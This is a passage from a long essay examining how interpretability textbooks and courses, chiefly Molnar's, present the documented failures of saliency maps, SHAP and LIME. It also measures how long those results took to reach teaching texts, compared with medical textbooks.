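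In Molnar's numerical example, four units have activations of 1, 0, −1 and −10 and receive the signals 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. The formula passes on 0.4 and 1.1, the numbers he prints, but his description in words would pass on only 0.4. The plain gradient also passes on only 0.4, so these four units cannot separate it from Guided Backpropagation. A fifth unit with activation 1 and signal −0.4 would separate them, because the plain gradient keeps the −0.4 and Guided Backpropagation sets it to zero.

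The main addition to the limitations is a box headed "Compare multiple methods". Molnar warns that small perturbations of an image can drastically change the explanation and advises, "Always validate explanations with multiple methods to ensure robustness."

This advice doesn't address the danger he describes, because applying a second method to the same photograph can't show whether a small change to the photograph would alter the first map. To find out, a reader would have to change the photograph slightly and run the same method again. SmoothGrad already does most of this, since it computes maps for about 50 noisy copies and averages them. Its users could compare those maps before averaging, preferably with less noise than SmoothGrad normally adds. Even 50 similar maps would not show that the method can withstand a deliberate attack, which changed the maps in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment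 far more than random noise did.

Comparing methods is also a poor test of whether a map is correct. In Molnar's photograph of the dog and the book, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and Grad-CAM does not, so a reader who follows the box might go with the two methods that agree and choose the dog. But Molnar says that SmoothGrad "is not a standalone explanation method", and here it only averages plain gradients, so the two matching maps come from one method.

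Attribution methods can agree perfectly even when the network has learned nothing. For the six-pixel strip with random weights, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both return $(0,0,-1,3,0,0)$. Two correct methods can also disagree. The plain gradient and gradient times input rank the features of $10x_1+x_2$ in opposite orders at $(0.1,5)$, and a reader who expects agreement would distrust both.

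The random-weights test would have been a better choice for the box. A reader can run the chosen method on an untrained copy of the network, which takes one extra map per photograph, and discard the method if the map hardly changes. Molnar describes this test in the paragraph right after the box, but as something Adebayo and colleagues did, not as something readers could do.

### The impossibility theorem as a caveat

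The passage on the impossibility theorem is the best new criticism of attribution in the edition. Citing Bilodeau and colleagues, Molnar writes in *Shapley Values* that readers should not interpret the scores as local "in the sense of gradients or neighborhood". He adds that a positive value does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction. The rising and falling one-feature models, which both gave a score of 0.5, illustrate this.

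He leaves out the theorem's conditions and does not say that a rule based on the scores may do no better than guessing. The omissions do little harm here, because he does not claim more than Bilodeau and colleagues proved, and someone about to read a SHAP chart needs to know the consequence more than the conditions.

Molnar also advises readers to look at Shapley values together with ceteris paribus plots or ICE plots, which draw the same kind of curve for many data points. Few of his other caveats include practical advice. Drawing either plot means querying the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues propose. For the two one-feature models, the ceteris paribus plots would rise in one case and fall in the other. Molnar wrote a chapter on ceteris paribus plots for the same edition.

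He could have mentioned there that the remedy, a ceteris paribus plot, can miss features that matter only together because it changes one feature at a time. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, raising either feature alone doesn't change the output, but raising both to 2 raises it to 2.

Molnar does not connect the theorem with his list of the method's strengths. The first strength is Efficiency, his name for completeness. The last is that the Shapley value is "the only explanation method with a solid theory", by which he means its four axioms. Two of these, Efficiency and Additivity, closely match the completeness and linearity that Bilodeau and colleagues assume. In the one-feature example, completeness hides the direction because it forces the score to equal the prediction minus the average prediction, which is 0.5 for both models.

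He also criticises LIME because its scores need not add up in this way. But that is why the theorem doesn't cover LIME, and in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments a version of LIME sometimes predicted local behaviour much better than SHAP did. A student who saw the two lists side by side would learn that completeness can make a method worse at predicting local behaviour.

Two paragraphs after the theorem, Molnar makes nearly the same point for a different reason. He says that Shapley values cannot tell people how much a raise would improve their credit score, because the method returns one number per feature and "no prediction model like LIME". His conclusion is right, but the comparison suggests that LIME can answer such questions reliably, although his own kernel-width example shows LIME giving effects of opposite sign for the same prediction.

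The theorem also applies to SHAP and integrated gradients, which Molnar covers in other chapters. In *SHAP*, he writes only that the disadvantages of Shapley values also apply and that "Shapley values can be misinterpreted", though he recommends reading the Shapley chapter first. In *Saliency Maps*, he describes integrated gradients as complete and never mentions the theorem.

### Hidden bias in the LIME and SHAP chapters

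Molnar ends the limitations section of his *LIME* chapter by writing that the data scientist can manipulate LIME explanations to hide biases, which makes them harder to trust. He cites Slack and colleagues, but the sentence describes his own kernel-width example better than their paper. In his example, a data scientist can choose the sign of an effect by choosing the kernel width, even though nobody has tampered with the model. Slack and colleagues instead rigged the model, while the person running LIME was honest.

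Molnar offers two ways to judge a LIME explanation, and neither would catch a rigged model. The first, fidelity, measures how closely LIME's simple model matches the black box on the altered copies. He lists it among LIME's strengths because it "gives us a good idea" of how reliable the explanation is. If the lender submits the model that returns $x_2$, the district column, LIME fits it exactly and gives the minority column a weight of zero. Fidelity is perfect, although the model rates every member of the minority as risky.

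Molnar's other advice on LIME is to try several kernel widths and "see for yourself if the explanations make sense", which he admits is the best he can offer. But a user who expects a positive effect will tend to keep the width that shows one and discard the surprising result that might have revealed a fault. The section on LIME for images has the same weakness. The network labels a bowl of home-baked bread a bagel, and Verena Haunschmid finds the explanation "very reasonable" although the label is wrong.

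In *SHAP*, Molnar keeps his paragraph about the "evil" data scientist, which still misidentifies who deceives whom, but he has improved other parts of the chapter. In 2022 he described nonzero scores for unused features as a drawback of TreeSHAP. He now distinguishes two versions of TreeSHAP, says that the software has switched to the one that computes ordinary Shapley values, and attributes the problem to the other. A box explains that the nonzero scores come from conditional sampling, so readers can now see that the choice of version affects the results.

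Molnar also reports that the `shap` software no longer uses Kernel SHAP by default. Slack and colleagues attacked Kernel SHAP, so a reader might wonder whether the warning is out of date. Molnar does not discuss this, but readers can work it out from his explanation of a newer estimator, the permutation method. This method puts the features in a random order, adds them one by one to a record drawn from the data, and then repeats the process in reverse order.

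If the lender's applicant is at $(1,1)$ and the drawn record is $(0,0)$, the forward pass goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and the reverse pass goes through $(0,1)$. The method therefore still queries the model on the two kinds of applicant who cannot exist. Averaged over the lender's records, its scores equal Kernel SHAP's. A dishonest owner still has that freedom with this faster estimator, although the owner might have to train a new detector to recognise the queries.

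### The introductory chapters

Molnar advises newcomers to begin with the introductory chapters, so what he writes there may reach more people than the caveats. In *Goals of Interpretability* he describes a company that must show regulators its model works as intended to get a medical device approved, and he calls interpretable machine learning "part of the solution". Slack and colleagues set their attack in almost the same situation, with a company that needs a regulator's approval. Mentioning the attack in this chapter would have reached the readers who most need to know about it.

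He is more cautious in *Methods Overview*. He writes that attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME are a kind of model on top of the model they explain, so they may be less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions. He credits the argument to a 2019 paper by Rudin and prefers ceteris paribus plots and counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the features would produce a different result. He says these "faithfully reflect the raw model predictions".

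This is good advice for an honest owner, and it is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, but it does not help against a dishonest one. For the lender's model that returns $x_2$, a ceteris paribus plot of the minority column at $(1,1)$ compares the outputs at $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. Both are 1, so the plot is flat and race appears not to matter. The plotted outputs are correct, but no applicant can have the values $(0,1)$.

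### What the new examples teach

Molnar says he gave the data examples more depth, and one of them shows a limitation more clearly than his lists do. In *Shapley Values* he explains a random forest that estimates the probability that a penguin is female. It gives one male Adelie a probability of 0.21, against an average of 0.51. When Molnar compares this bird with all the penguins in the data, its bill length contributes most towards a prediction of female, while most of the other features contribute towards male. When he compares it only with other Adelies, its body weight becomes the reason for the low probability. Adelies have short bills for penguins, which is presumably why the bill stands out only in the first comparison.

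The two charts use the same model, bird and method, and differ only in their reference data. Molnar puts this comparison in the worked example, before the strengths and limitations, and tells readers to pick a meaningful reference dataset. Students learn that Shapley values depend on the baseline while they learn to compute them, so the limitation is a central lesson, at least within the example. Less than three weeks after the edition came out, he devoted a newsletter issue to the same point, subtitled "Or why height doesn't matter in the NBA". A very tall person is about average among professional basketball players, so height can get a score near zero when they are the reference group.

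Other new examples contain mistakes. In the bicycle example in *Shapley Values*, Molnar writes that a prediction of 4,945 rentals is 422 below the average of 4,524, but it is above the average. In *SHAP* he trains a forest to predict a penguin's sex, then interprets several charts as if it predicted whether the bird is an Adelie. He writes, for instance, that body mass changes "the predicted probability for Adelie" by 25 percentage points.

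These mistakes matter because he recommends interpretation as a way to find them. In *Goals of Interpretability* he tells readers that if feature effects contradict what they know, they "may have switched target classes". That is good advice, and it applied to his own cancer example, where the outcome was reversed for two editions. But the check works only when readers know what effects to expect, and few have firm expectations about penguin bills.

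### Molnar's book on SHAP

*Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (Molnar, 2023) covers a single method, so it has much more room to discuss that method's failures. Its limitations chapter has ten headings in five pages. The first is about how much computation SHAP takes, and others include "No consensus on what an attribution should look like" and "SHAP values don't enable user actions". "You can fool SHAP" is on the same page as "Unrealistic data when features are correlated", which finally puts the deception next to the inputs that make it possible. But the entries are still caveats of about half a page each, in the same style as those in the general textbook.

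Molnar's more interesting treatment comes earlier, where he uses a function with interactions to teach that SHAP values have a "global" component, and then that they differ from a "what-if" analysis. A student needs these two ideas to understand the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. In the one-feature example, the falling models were identical near the input, and their scores differed only because the models behaved differently far from it.

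The next chapter, "The Correlation Problem", is eight pages long. Molnar starts with extrapolation, meaning predictions for off-distribution inputs, and offers three solutions: reduce correlation in the model, explain correlated features together, or use conditional sampling. All of this is in the middle of the book, before the chapters on random forests, images and text. In the image and text chapters, he has readers vary the masker, the rule that fills in missing features, so they see the choice of baseline change the result. So correlation and the baseline are close to being central lessons in this book, while deliberate deception remains a caveat.

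Molnar is also more candid about fairness in the SHAP book's opening example than in *Shapley Values*, where he counts the fair division of the prediction as a strength and only briefly says that the axioms define what fair means. In the example, Alice, Bob and Charlie share a taxi that costs \$51, and their Shapley shares are \$5.50, \$15.50 and \$30. Molnar points out that they could instead split the fare equally, at \$17 each, or pay what each added in order of arrival, at \$15, \$10 and \$26. He adds that no definition of fairness would satisfy everyone.

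The same example shows why a common reading of Shapley values is wrong. Alice's share is \$5.50, but if she stays behind, Bob and Charlie still pay \$51, because the route passes her home anyway and Bob insists on the larger car. Likewise, a feature's Shapley value does not measure how the prediction would change without that feature.

Molnar's preface helps explain why textbooks keep methods with known failures. After leaving SHAP out of his first book, he ran a Twitter survey on which interpretation methods people used, without listing SHAP as an option. Most respondents chose "Other", and many commented that SHAP was missing. When he submitted research on other methods to conferences, he was told more than once to work on SHAP or LIME instead, advice he considers misguided.

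He also lists reasons for SHAP's popularity, including a prestigious conference, good timing and free software with many plots. None of these is evidence that the scores are right. An author whose readers already use SHAP at work has a good reason to teach it whatever the theorems prove, and then has to decide how early in the book to discuss its limits.

### Two books by other authors

Ajay Thampi's *Interpretable AI* follows the same order as Molnar's textbook. In Manning's outline of *Model agnostic methods*, the chapter on explaining single predictions, readers first learn about deep neural networks and how to build one. They then learn and apply LIME, SHAP and Anchors, a method that states the reasons for a prediction as rules. The outline ends with the strengths and weaknesses of these methods.

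The second edition of Masís's *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* (2023), a book of practical examples, has a chapter called "Interpretation Challenges" before the chapters on model-agnostic methods, and a later section that compares SHAP with LIME. The first edition came out in 2021, before Krishna and colleagues had measured how often such methods conflict, and the second came out more than a year after their paper.

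A section like this is the natural place to teach that attribution methods disagree, but the comparison only makes sense if the author first says what each method measures. For the same prediction of the two-feature model, LIME with small random noise gives 10 and 1, while SHAP gives −2 and 0. A student who doesn't know what these numbers measure can only guess which method is better.

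## Courses that teach the failures first, and the case for and against

Lecturers can start a lesson with a method's failures more easily than Molnar can, since he would have to rebuild chapters that people use for reference. Kris Sankaran did this in *Saliency Maps*, notes dated 6 April 2026 for a Wisconsin course. In early 2025, the lecturers of L193, Cambridge's master's course *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had a student present the random-weights test.

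Other lecturers teach the failures later. Lakkaraju's *Explainable Machine Learning*, an undated slide deck on a Harvard course site, covers the methods first and then their limits in about 20 slides. LMU Munich's *LIME Pitfalls* and *Increasing Trust in Explanations* are short slide sets about problems and possible checks. Guestrin (2022) presents LIME, which he helped to invent, in *AI Ethics*, a lecture for Stanford's machine-learning course CS229.

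| Material | Random-weights test | Models that hide bias | Role of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankaran, Wisconsin | Main topic | No | Central lesson |
| Cambridge, 2025 | Student presentation, week 3 | No | Central lesson of one presentation, caveat in the lectures |
| Munich, *LIME Pitfalls* | No | Slide 9 of 11 | One of seven pitfalls |
| Munich, *Increasing Trust in Explanations* | No | Slide 3 of 7 | A way to test explanation methods |
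| Lakkaraju, Harvard | Slides 51–54 | Slides 60–68 | A long block after the methods |
| Guestrin, Stanford | No | No | One closing slide of general caveats |

None of this material covers the disagreement study or the impossibility theorem. Lakkaraju's latest references are from 2020, before either result existed, but the Cambridge and Wisconsin lecturers could have included both.

### A failure that students can run

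Before introducing any method, Sankaran states that a saliency map should reflect the trained model and not just the structure of the image. The notes then describe the randomisation tests as negative controls, experimenters' term for a set-up that deliberately contains no signal. Students therefore learn what would count as failure before they see an attractive map.

In the code exercise, students load ResNet-18, a standard image network, and give it a photograph of a cockatoo, which it classifies correctly. They compute an integrated-gradients map, replace the weights of the last block of layers with random numbers, and compute the map again. They repeat this for each earlier block and for the first convolutional layer, and compare each new map with the original by rank correlation. The correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.55 after the first replacement, then stays almost level at 0.53, 0.50,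 0.52 and 0.51.

Sankaran comments that the correlations drop and that the bird disappears from the map. But a correlation of about 0.5 is far from zero, so much of the ranking seems not to depend on the weights that the students replaced. The code takes absolute values before comparing, which is the measure on which integrated gradients looked worst in 2018. Students could remove that step and see whether the signed scores behave differently, as they do for some methods according to the notes. The code also keeps the final layer's trained weights, so the network never becomes completely random.

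The notes' formula for integrated gradients averages the slopes along the path but mistakenly omits the last step, which multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline. The omission hides the reason for the leftover correlation, because that multiplication makes the photograph visible in the map. In one exercise, students decide whether integrated gradients and the plain gradient give the same map for a linear model. They do under the notes' formula, but the students' software includes the multiplication, so its scores would differ from the gradient, as they do in the two-feature example.

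Sankaran also notes that integrated gradients highlights the bird more clearly than the plain gradient, and concludes that the gradients must be saturating, meaning that the function has gone flat. But integrated gradients also multiplies by the difference between the input and a baseline, which could equally explain the clearer bird. The lesson warns against this kind of inference from a good-looking picture, and a lecturer could turn the example into a good exercise.

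### Cambridge, where a student presents the test

In the first week of the University of Cambridge's L193 course in 2025, the lecturers taught SHAP, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad without covering any of the four results. As an example of successful debugging, they showed an X-ray in which a saliency map had exposed a manufacturing artefact. A week later, after teaching Grad-CAM, they criticised feature attribution because single pixels mean little to people, the maps don't tell anyone what to do, and attackers can manipulate them. They used these criticisms to introduce concept-based methods, which score ideas such as "stripes" instead of pixels. A student could easily take the failures as a reason to move on to the next method rather than as something to check for.

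In the third week, a student presented Adebayo and colleagues' paper. The slides cover both randomisation tests, the similarity measures and the outline that remains when a method multiplies by the input. The student criticises the paper for testing only images and few kinds of network, but leaves out the objections of Yona and Greenfeld and of Binder and colleagues, which were two to four years old by then. In their recap, the University of Cambridge lecturers said that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM "seem to be the only methods" to pass the tests, which is a careful summary of the 2018 results.

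According to the University of Cambridge syllabus for that year, presentations took six of the course's 16 hours and counted for 10% of the mark. The presenter had to read the paper closely, and the other students heard about it for 10 or 15 minutes and had to submit a question. A mini-project worth 70% let students reimplement one of 20 papers, including Dombrowski and colleagues' work on manipulated heat maps, so a student could have spent weeks building an attack.

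The student presentations are now disappearing. The University of Cambridge materials for 2025–26 list ten lectures, three practicals and no student presentations, although the course page for that year still sets aside six hours for them. For 2026–27 the renamed course, *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence*, has ten hours of lectures and six of practicals. One objective used to be for students to identify the "uses and limitations" of saliency methods, but they are now expected to "implement and evaluate" them. This could be better for teaching the negative results, since a practical on feature attribution is a natural place for the random-weights test, but only if the lecturers include it.

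### Munich, Harvard and Stanford

The Munich lecturers explain the rigged models better than Molnar does. The second slide of *LIME Pitfalls* describes how LIME samples unlikely data points, and the slide on hidden bias shows in three steps how a dishonest developer exploits them. The course also shows an explanation failing without any dishonesty. A random forest gives a loan applicant a probability of 0.143, while a linear explanation with three features gives the same person 0.283. A more flexible explanation with all nine features gives 0.148 but is much harder to read.

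In *Increasing Trust in Explanations*, the lecturers present the rigged model as a test of whether an explanation method can be fooled. They also teach students to train a classifier that recognises unrealistic inputs, the component Slack and colleagues used to hide the bias. The last part of the slides measures robustness by how much explanations differ between similar people, with zero as the best value. The lender's model that returns $x_2$ would score zero, because LIME gives every applicant the same weights. Robustness can't reveal a rigged model, and the slides would be better if the lecturers warned students about this.

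Lakkaraju, a co-author of the paper on rigged models, sorts the problems into faithfulness, stability and fragility, and explains step by step how to build such a model. One slide overstates the result on shuffled labels with the line that shuffling "didn't impact explanations!" Shuffling had little effect on Guided Backpropagation but substantially changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. Harvard University's *Practicum 3*, a 2020 class on saliency maps, went further than the other courses by assigning only critical papers. Its six readings include the papers on the constant-shift experiment, the altered photographs and the rigged models.

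The last of the 54 slides in Guestrin's lecture lists "typical challenges": explanations can be too simplistic, unstable and not causal, or can miss what the user needs to know. Lee (2022), a co-inventor of SHAP, took a different approach in a Washington course the same year, which included a part called "Sanity checks for XAI" (explainable artificial intelligence). She showed that explanations should change significantly under randomisation, and that some surprisingly don't.

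### The case for imperfect methods

Molnar defends the use of flawed methods in an issue of his newsletter, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He calls the opposite attitude "explainability perfectionism" and compares it to that of a statistician he once worked with, who kept listing unsolvable limitations when clients needed a decision. Molnar once got a shock from touching a toaster's heating element with a spoon, but he still thinks toasters do more good than harm. Similarly, he argues that people should stop using a method if it does more harm than good, and that a paper showing it misled people in one scenario doesn't prove this.

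Guestrin's lecture contains the kind of evidence Molnar needs. LIME had shown that the newsgroup classifier relied on irrelevant words, and the classifier was right on only 57% of recent posts. Guestrin also describes a test in which 27 people judged the classifier that mistook huskies for wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in the original paper that ten of the 27 trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and three trusted it afterwards.

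Molnar's own evidence is weaker. He says that SHAP values reproduce the slope of a linear model and the curves of an additive one. That is true when the values are plotted across many data points, but not of the scores for one input, as the rising and falling one-feature models showed. He also reports that permutation importance, partial dependence plots and SHAP usually gave him a coherent picture. But these tools do different jobs, and the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues found were between methods that score the same prediction.

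The toaster comparison also breaks down because people notice a burn at once, but a doctor with a misleading heat map may never find out. Molnar concedes that measuring the net benefit is hardly feasible, because it would take a representative sample of all real uses and a way to score them. His test therefore can't show whether the benefits outweigh the harms, so he relies on experience.

### The case for interpretable models

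Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can read directly. Her main argument is that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. The Munich example of 0.143 against 0.283 is a case of this.

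Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. Her example is a short list of rules about age, sex and prior offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. In a tutorial, Ghalebikesabi uses one of Rudin's figures under the title "Saliency maps are informative and elicit trust!" and then shows it again with a question mark. In the figure, the saliency maps for labelling a husky as "husky" and as "transverse flute" look nearly the same.

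Her proposal would have stopped the dishonest lender, and it gives more protection than any warning about LIME. A regulator who can read the whole model sees the branch that treats unrealistic inputs differently, so Slack and colleagues' trick fails.

Lakkaraju accepts Rudin's advice whenever an interpretable model is accurate enough, but defends post-hoc explanation for people who have too little data to build a model or who have only someone else's proprietary one. Readable models can mislead too. In an example from LMU Munich's *Pitfalls and Best Practices*, five features have equal true effects, and two of them are almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Lasso, a common kind of linear regression, drops one of the pair and gives the other about 1.5 times as much weight, while ridge, another kind, gives them similar weights. Students can read every weight in the lasso model and still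 wrongly conclude that the dropped feature has no effect.

### The case for starting with the question

The last slide of *Pitfalls and Best Practices* advises that the goal "should guide the choice of interpretation method". Kim (2021), a co-author of the randomisation tests, made a similar point in a talk on medical imaging. She said that an imperfect hammer may be good enough, depending on the job.

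A course built on this idea would give students a question before a method. To learn whether raising an income would raise a credit score, they would change the income and run the model again, because the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that SHAP can't guarantee the right answer. To compare a prediction with an average, they would use SHAP and choose the reference data deliberately. Students would learn from the negative results which tool fits which job. This seems to me the best use of the results, because it is as practical as Molnar's approach but doesn't rely on an unmeasured net benefit.

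Teaching the failures first is also the most demanding approach, because students need a hypothesis before they can choose a method to test it. People often explore a model because they don't yet know what to ask. Even when they do know, there may be no good method for answering the question.

### What each student would do with a chest X-ray

*When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook for the medical-imaging conference MICCAI, provides a case with a known answer. Students train a small network to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays after adding a bright square to every image, at the top left for pneumonia and at the bottom right for healthy lungs. The network correctly classifies 100% of marked test images and 67.1% of unmarked ones. Always answering "pneumonia" would be right about 62.5% of the time, so the network has learned little besides the square.

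The students then measure how much of each saliency map falls on the square in one marked image, and how fast the prediction collapses when they delete the highest-ranked pixels. A lower deletion score means a faster collapse.

| Method | Share of the map on the marker | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2% | 0.78 |
| Plain gradient | 26% | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 27% | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 57% | 0.86 |
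| Occlusion | 100% | 0.30 |

Grad-CAM puts 2% of its attribution on the square, hardly more than a uniform map would, since the square covers 1.6% of the image. Yet Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests of 2018. It also has the second-best deletion score, although the notebook's commentary calls this score relatively high. The notebook runs its randomisation checks only on the plain gradient, which passes, so students never see a method fail them.

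Suppose each student has a marked X-ray and the network's verdict of pneumonia, and doesn't know about the square.

A student who follows Molnar would treat an attribution map as a useful hint. A Grad-CAM map would mislead them, because its patch over the lungs would look reassuring. If the student compares several methods, as Molnar's book recommends, occlusion and integrated gradients highlight the corner. The student then has to decide which maps to believe, and Grad-CAM would get better deletion scores than integrated gradients.

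Rudin's student would refuse to approve the network on the basis of any map, which protects patients in this case. The student would ask for something like the case-based network for mammograms by Barnett and colleagues, which explains its predictions by comparing parts of the image with earlier cases. Jamnik, Shams and Espinosa Zarlenga (2025) cite the Barnett paper in the first Cambridge lecture as evidence that ordinary networks can focus mostly on healthy tissue. If a case-based network had learned the square, a corner of the film would probably appear among its reasons. But a hospital that has already bought a black box can only reject it, and the hidden layers of a case-based network still determine which parts count as similar.

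A student who starts with the question might ask whether the model's prediction depends on anything outside the lungs. Covering the two corners lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia from 1.00 to 0.40, which answers the question without an attribution map. But to think of covering the corners, the student has to suspect them already or search the image. Occlusion searches by sliding a grey square over the whole image and recording each drop in probability. It works perfectly here partly by luck, because the square is exactly as large as the marker. No square would find a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's brightness. To find that, the student needs X-rays from another hospital.

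This student does best, partly by using an attribution method, but the other two approaches are useful in some situations. A developer looking for bugs loses little by following a misleading heat map. Someone who has to approve a device for patients should take Rudin's position, at least until the developer has shown results from other hospitals.

### Whether the warnings change what people do

There is hardly any evidence on whether teaching the limitations changes how people use explanations, and none of the courses described here reports measuring it. The test with 27 people shows that correct explanations can change trust in a bad model, but it didn't compare people who had heard warnings with people who hadn't. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, data scientists who knew from experience that methods conflict still often chose between them by habit, which suggests that knowing about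 a problem isn't enough.

A lecturer could easily test this directly by teaching the methods first to half of a class and the failures first to the other half. Weeks later, the lecturer would show everyone the Grad-CAM map of the marked X-ray and count how many in each group ask for another check before accepting the verdict. One class is probably too small, however. The Cambridge course admits at most 20 students, and if seven of ten in one group and three of ten in the other asked for a check, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time if the order made no difference.

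## How long each result took to reach teaching texts

Each delay starts in the month the result became public: October 2018 for the randomisation tests, November 2019 for the models that hide their bias, February 2022 for the disagreement study, and December 2022 for Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook dated October 2023, has a separate section on the randomisation tests. It explains the random-weights test well, noting that SmoothGrad maps turn into something like a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. But it changes the shuffled-labels test. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether the map changes, while the textbook requires that the new map not highlight anything useful for the original task. A faithful map could fail the textbook's version, because a network that memorises shuffled digit labels still has to look at the digits,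 which are all the images contain.

Manning's outline of the fifth chapter of Thampi's *Interpretable AI*, *Saliency mapping*, lists the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad as techniques to learn, and includes sanity checks on them among the chapter's aims. Two of the four techniques failed those checks in 2018. The outline is undated, so it doesn't show how long that result took to reach the book.

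### One delay worked out two ways

Molnar's changelog shows when his book added the warning that Shapley values assume independent features, an assumption already present in the SHAP paper of May 2017. The warning is absent from the entry for version 0.6, dated 2 November 2018, and appears in the entry for version 0.7, dated 21 November. It therefore took about 18 months to reach the website and 21 months to reach the first edition, version 1.0, which came out on 21 February 2019.

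The gap is only three months because a new edition happened to come out soon after. A passage written just after an edition could take three years to appear in the next one. The changelog does not date the passages on the four main results, so the table below gives edition dates for Molnar. Website readers may have seen the passages earlier.

The delays also depend on which publication date is used. Molnar cites the theorem's January 2024 journal version in the third edition's bibliography, and counting from then reduces his delay from 27 months to 14. Slack and colleagues presented their paper at a conference in February 2020, and counting from then would reduce his delay for that result from 28 months to 25.

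### The delays

| Result | Molnar's textbook | *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023 | Harvard 2020 and Washington 2022 | Cambridge, early 2025 | Wisconsin, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation tests, October 2018 | 41 months, caveat | 60 months, own section | 39–50 months, part of a lecture (Washington) | About 76 months, student presentation | 90 months, central lesson |
| Models that hide bias, November 2019 | 28 months, caveat | Not found | 2–13 months, assigned reading (Harvard) | Not found | Not found |
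| Disagreement study, February 2022 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Impossibility theorem, December 2022 | 27 months, caveat with advice | Not found | Not yet public | Not found | Not found |

A result marked "not found" may still have been covered, because slides leave out most of what a lecturer says and an author can explain a problem without naming the paper that established it. The evidence is firmest for Molnar's book, whose complete bibliography does not list Krishna and colleagues. The course figures are upper limits because they are based on the year of the surviving material, and a lecturer may have taught the result earlier.

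Three of the eight delays in the table are for Molnar's book, and they depend largely on when its editions came out. The editions appeared about three years apart, in February 2019, March 2022 and, according to Molnar, on 13 March 2025. With that gap, a result published at a random time waits about 18 months on average for the next edition, even if Molnar reads it the same day. The rigged models and the theorem were both included in the first edition published after them, so their delays of 28 and 27 months are almost no evidence of how quickly Molnar noticed them.

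The first edition, which had no chapter on saliency maps, did not include the randomisation tests. The disagreement study became public a month before the second edition, too late to expect its inclusion, but the third edition left it out as well.

The table does not show theorems taking longer than experiments to reach teaching texts, but it contains only one theorem. A rough count in Molnar's third-edition bibliography points the other way. He lists four of eight experiments, including those by Ghorbani, Kindermans, Adebayo and Slack with their colleagues but not those by Dombrowski, Heo, Krishna and Casper with theirs. Of six proofs about the limits of attribution scores, he lists only the one by Bilodeau and colleagues. He omits those by Srinivas and Fleuret, Han and colleagues, and Marques-Silva and Huang, as well as the paper on recourse and robustness. (The entries under "Fokkema"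 belong to a different researcher.) He also omits the proof by Ancona and colleagues, which the second edition listed. One or two papers could close the gap between experiments and proofs, and the count depends on which papers one includes.

Courses can be faster than books, as the Harvard class was, but the rest of the table doesn't show that they usually are. The Cambridge and Wisconsin lecturers took up the randomisation tests later than Molnar did, as far as the surviving material shows. The theorem had been public for over two years when the Cambridge course ran and for more than three when Sankaran dated the Wisconsin notes. The Munich seminar's quick, student-written book, *Limitations of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2020), did no better. It is dated 5 October 2020, 11 months after Slack and colleagues posted their attack on LIME, but its preface doesn't include a dishonest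 model owner among the four situations it lists in which interpretation methods may fail.

### Heart attacks and medical textbooks

Medical researchers have measured this kind of delay with much better data. In *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*, Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992) compared trials of heart-attack treatments with the advice experts were giving at the time. They collected randomised trials of treatments meant to reduce deaths, and took the advice from review articles and every edition of the general medical textbooks and manuals in English. Two of them recorded the advice and settled disagreements by discussion.

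They used cumulative meta-analysis to date the evidence. They pooled the first trials of a treatment, repeated the calculation each time another trial came out, and noted when the combined result became statistically significant. They could then count the years from that point until more than half of the experts recommended the treatment.

In the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, Drummond Rennie and Iain Chalmers report a gap of 13 years for thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve clots, and 10 years for antiplatelet drugs, which stop clots from forming. Seven years after pooled trials had established, at the 0.001 level, that thrombolytic drugs reduced deaths by about 20%, 14 reviews either did not mention the drugs or called them experimental. Some experts also kept recommending treatments that did not reduce mortality or might have been harmful.

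Rennie and Chalmers also describe how Chalmers told a House of Lords committee about one such case. Five years after a systematic review showed that dissolving the clot saves lives, the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still said that the benefit was not established. A newspaper then ran a front-page story about outdated manuals, and the *Lancet* later published a defence of textbooks.

For the first four years of the 10-year delay for antiplatelet drugs, nobody had published a pooled analysis, so an expert would have had to do the calculation. A published analysis was then available for the remaining six years. Only those six years resemble the delays in the table, because a reader of Adebayo and colleagues did not have to pool any results.

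The measures also differ, because Antman and colleagues required a majority of experts, while the table records the first appearance in each text. By a majority standard, the randomisation tests have reached the teaching texts, since they appear in every column, but the theorem and the disagreement study have not.

The medical comparison is also imperfect because the stakes differ. Trials of clot-dissolving drugs measured deaths, and a doctor who learned about the drugs knew what to do next. No study has measured what happens to patients or borrowers when a textbook leaves out the disagreement study, so a three-year delay there can't be called harmful in the same sense. The medical case still shows that expert authors can miss strong evidence for a decade, even with no theorem or technical dispute in the way.

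### Famous experiments in psychology textbooks

Psychology textbooks are a closer parallel, because they already teach the experiments that critics attack. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo had volunteers play guards and prisoners, and concluded that the situation had made the guards cruel. Critics dispute both his conclusion and his method, arguing for example that the participants could guess how he wanted them to behave.

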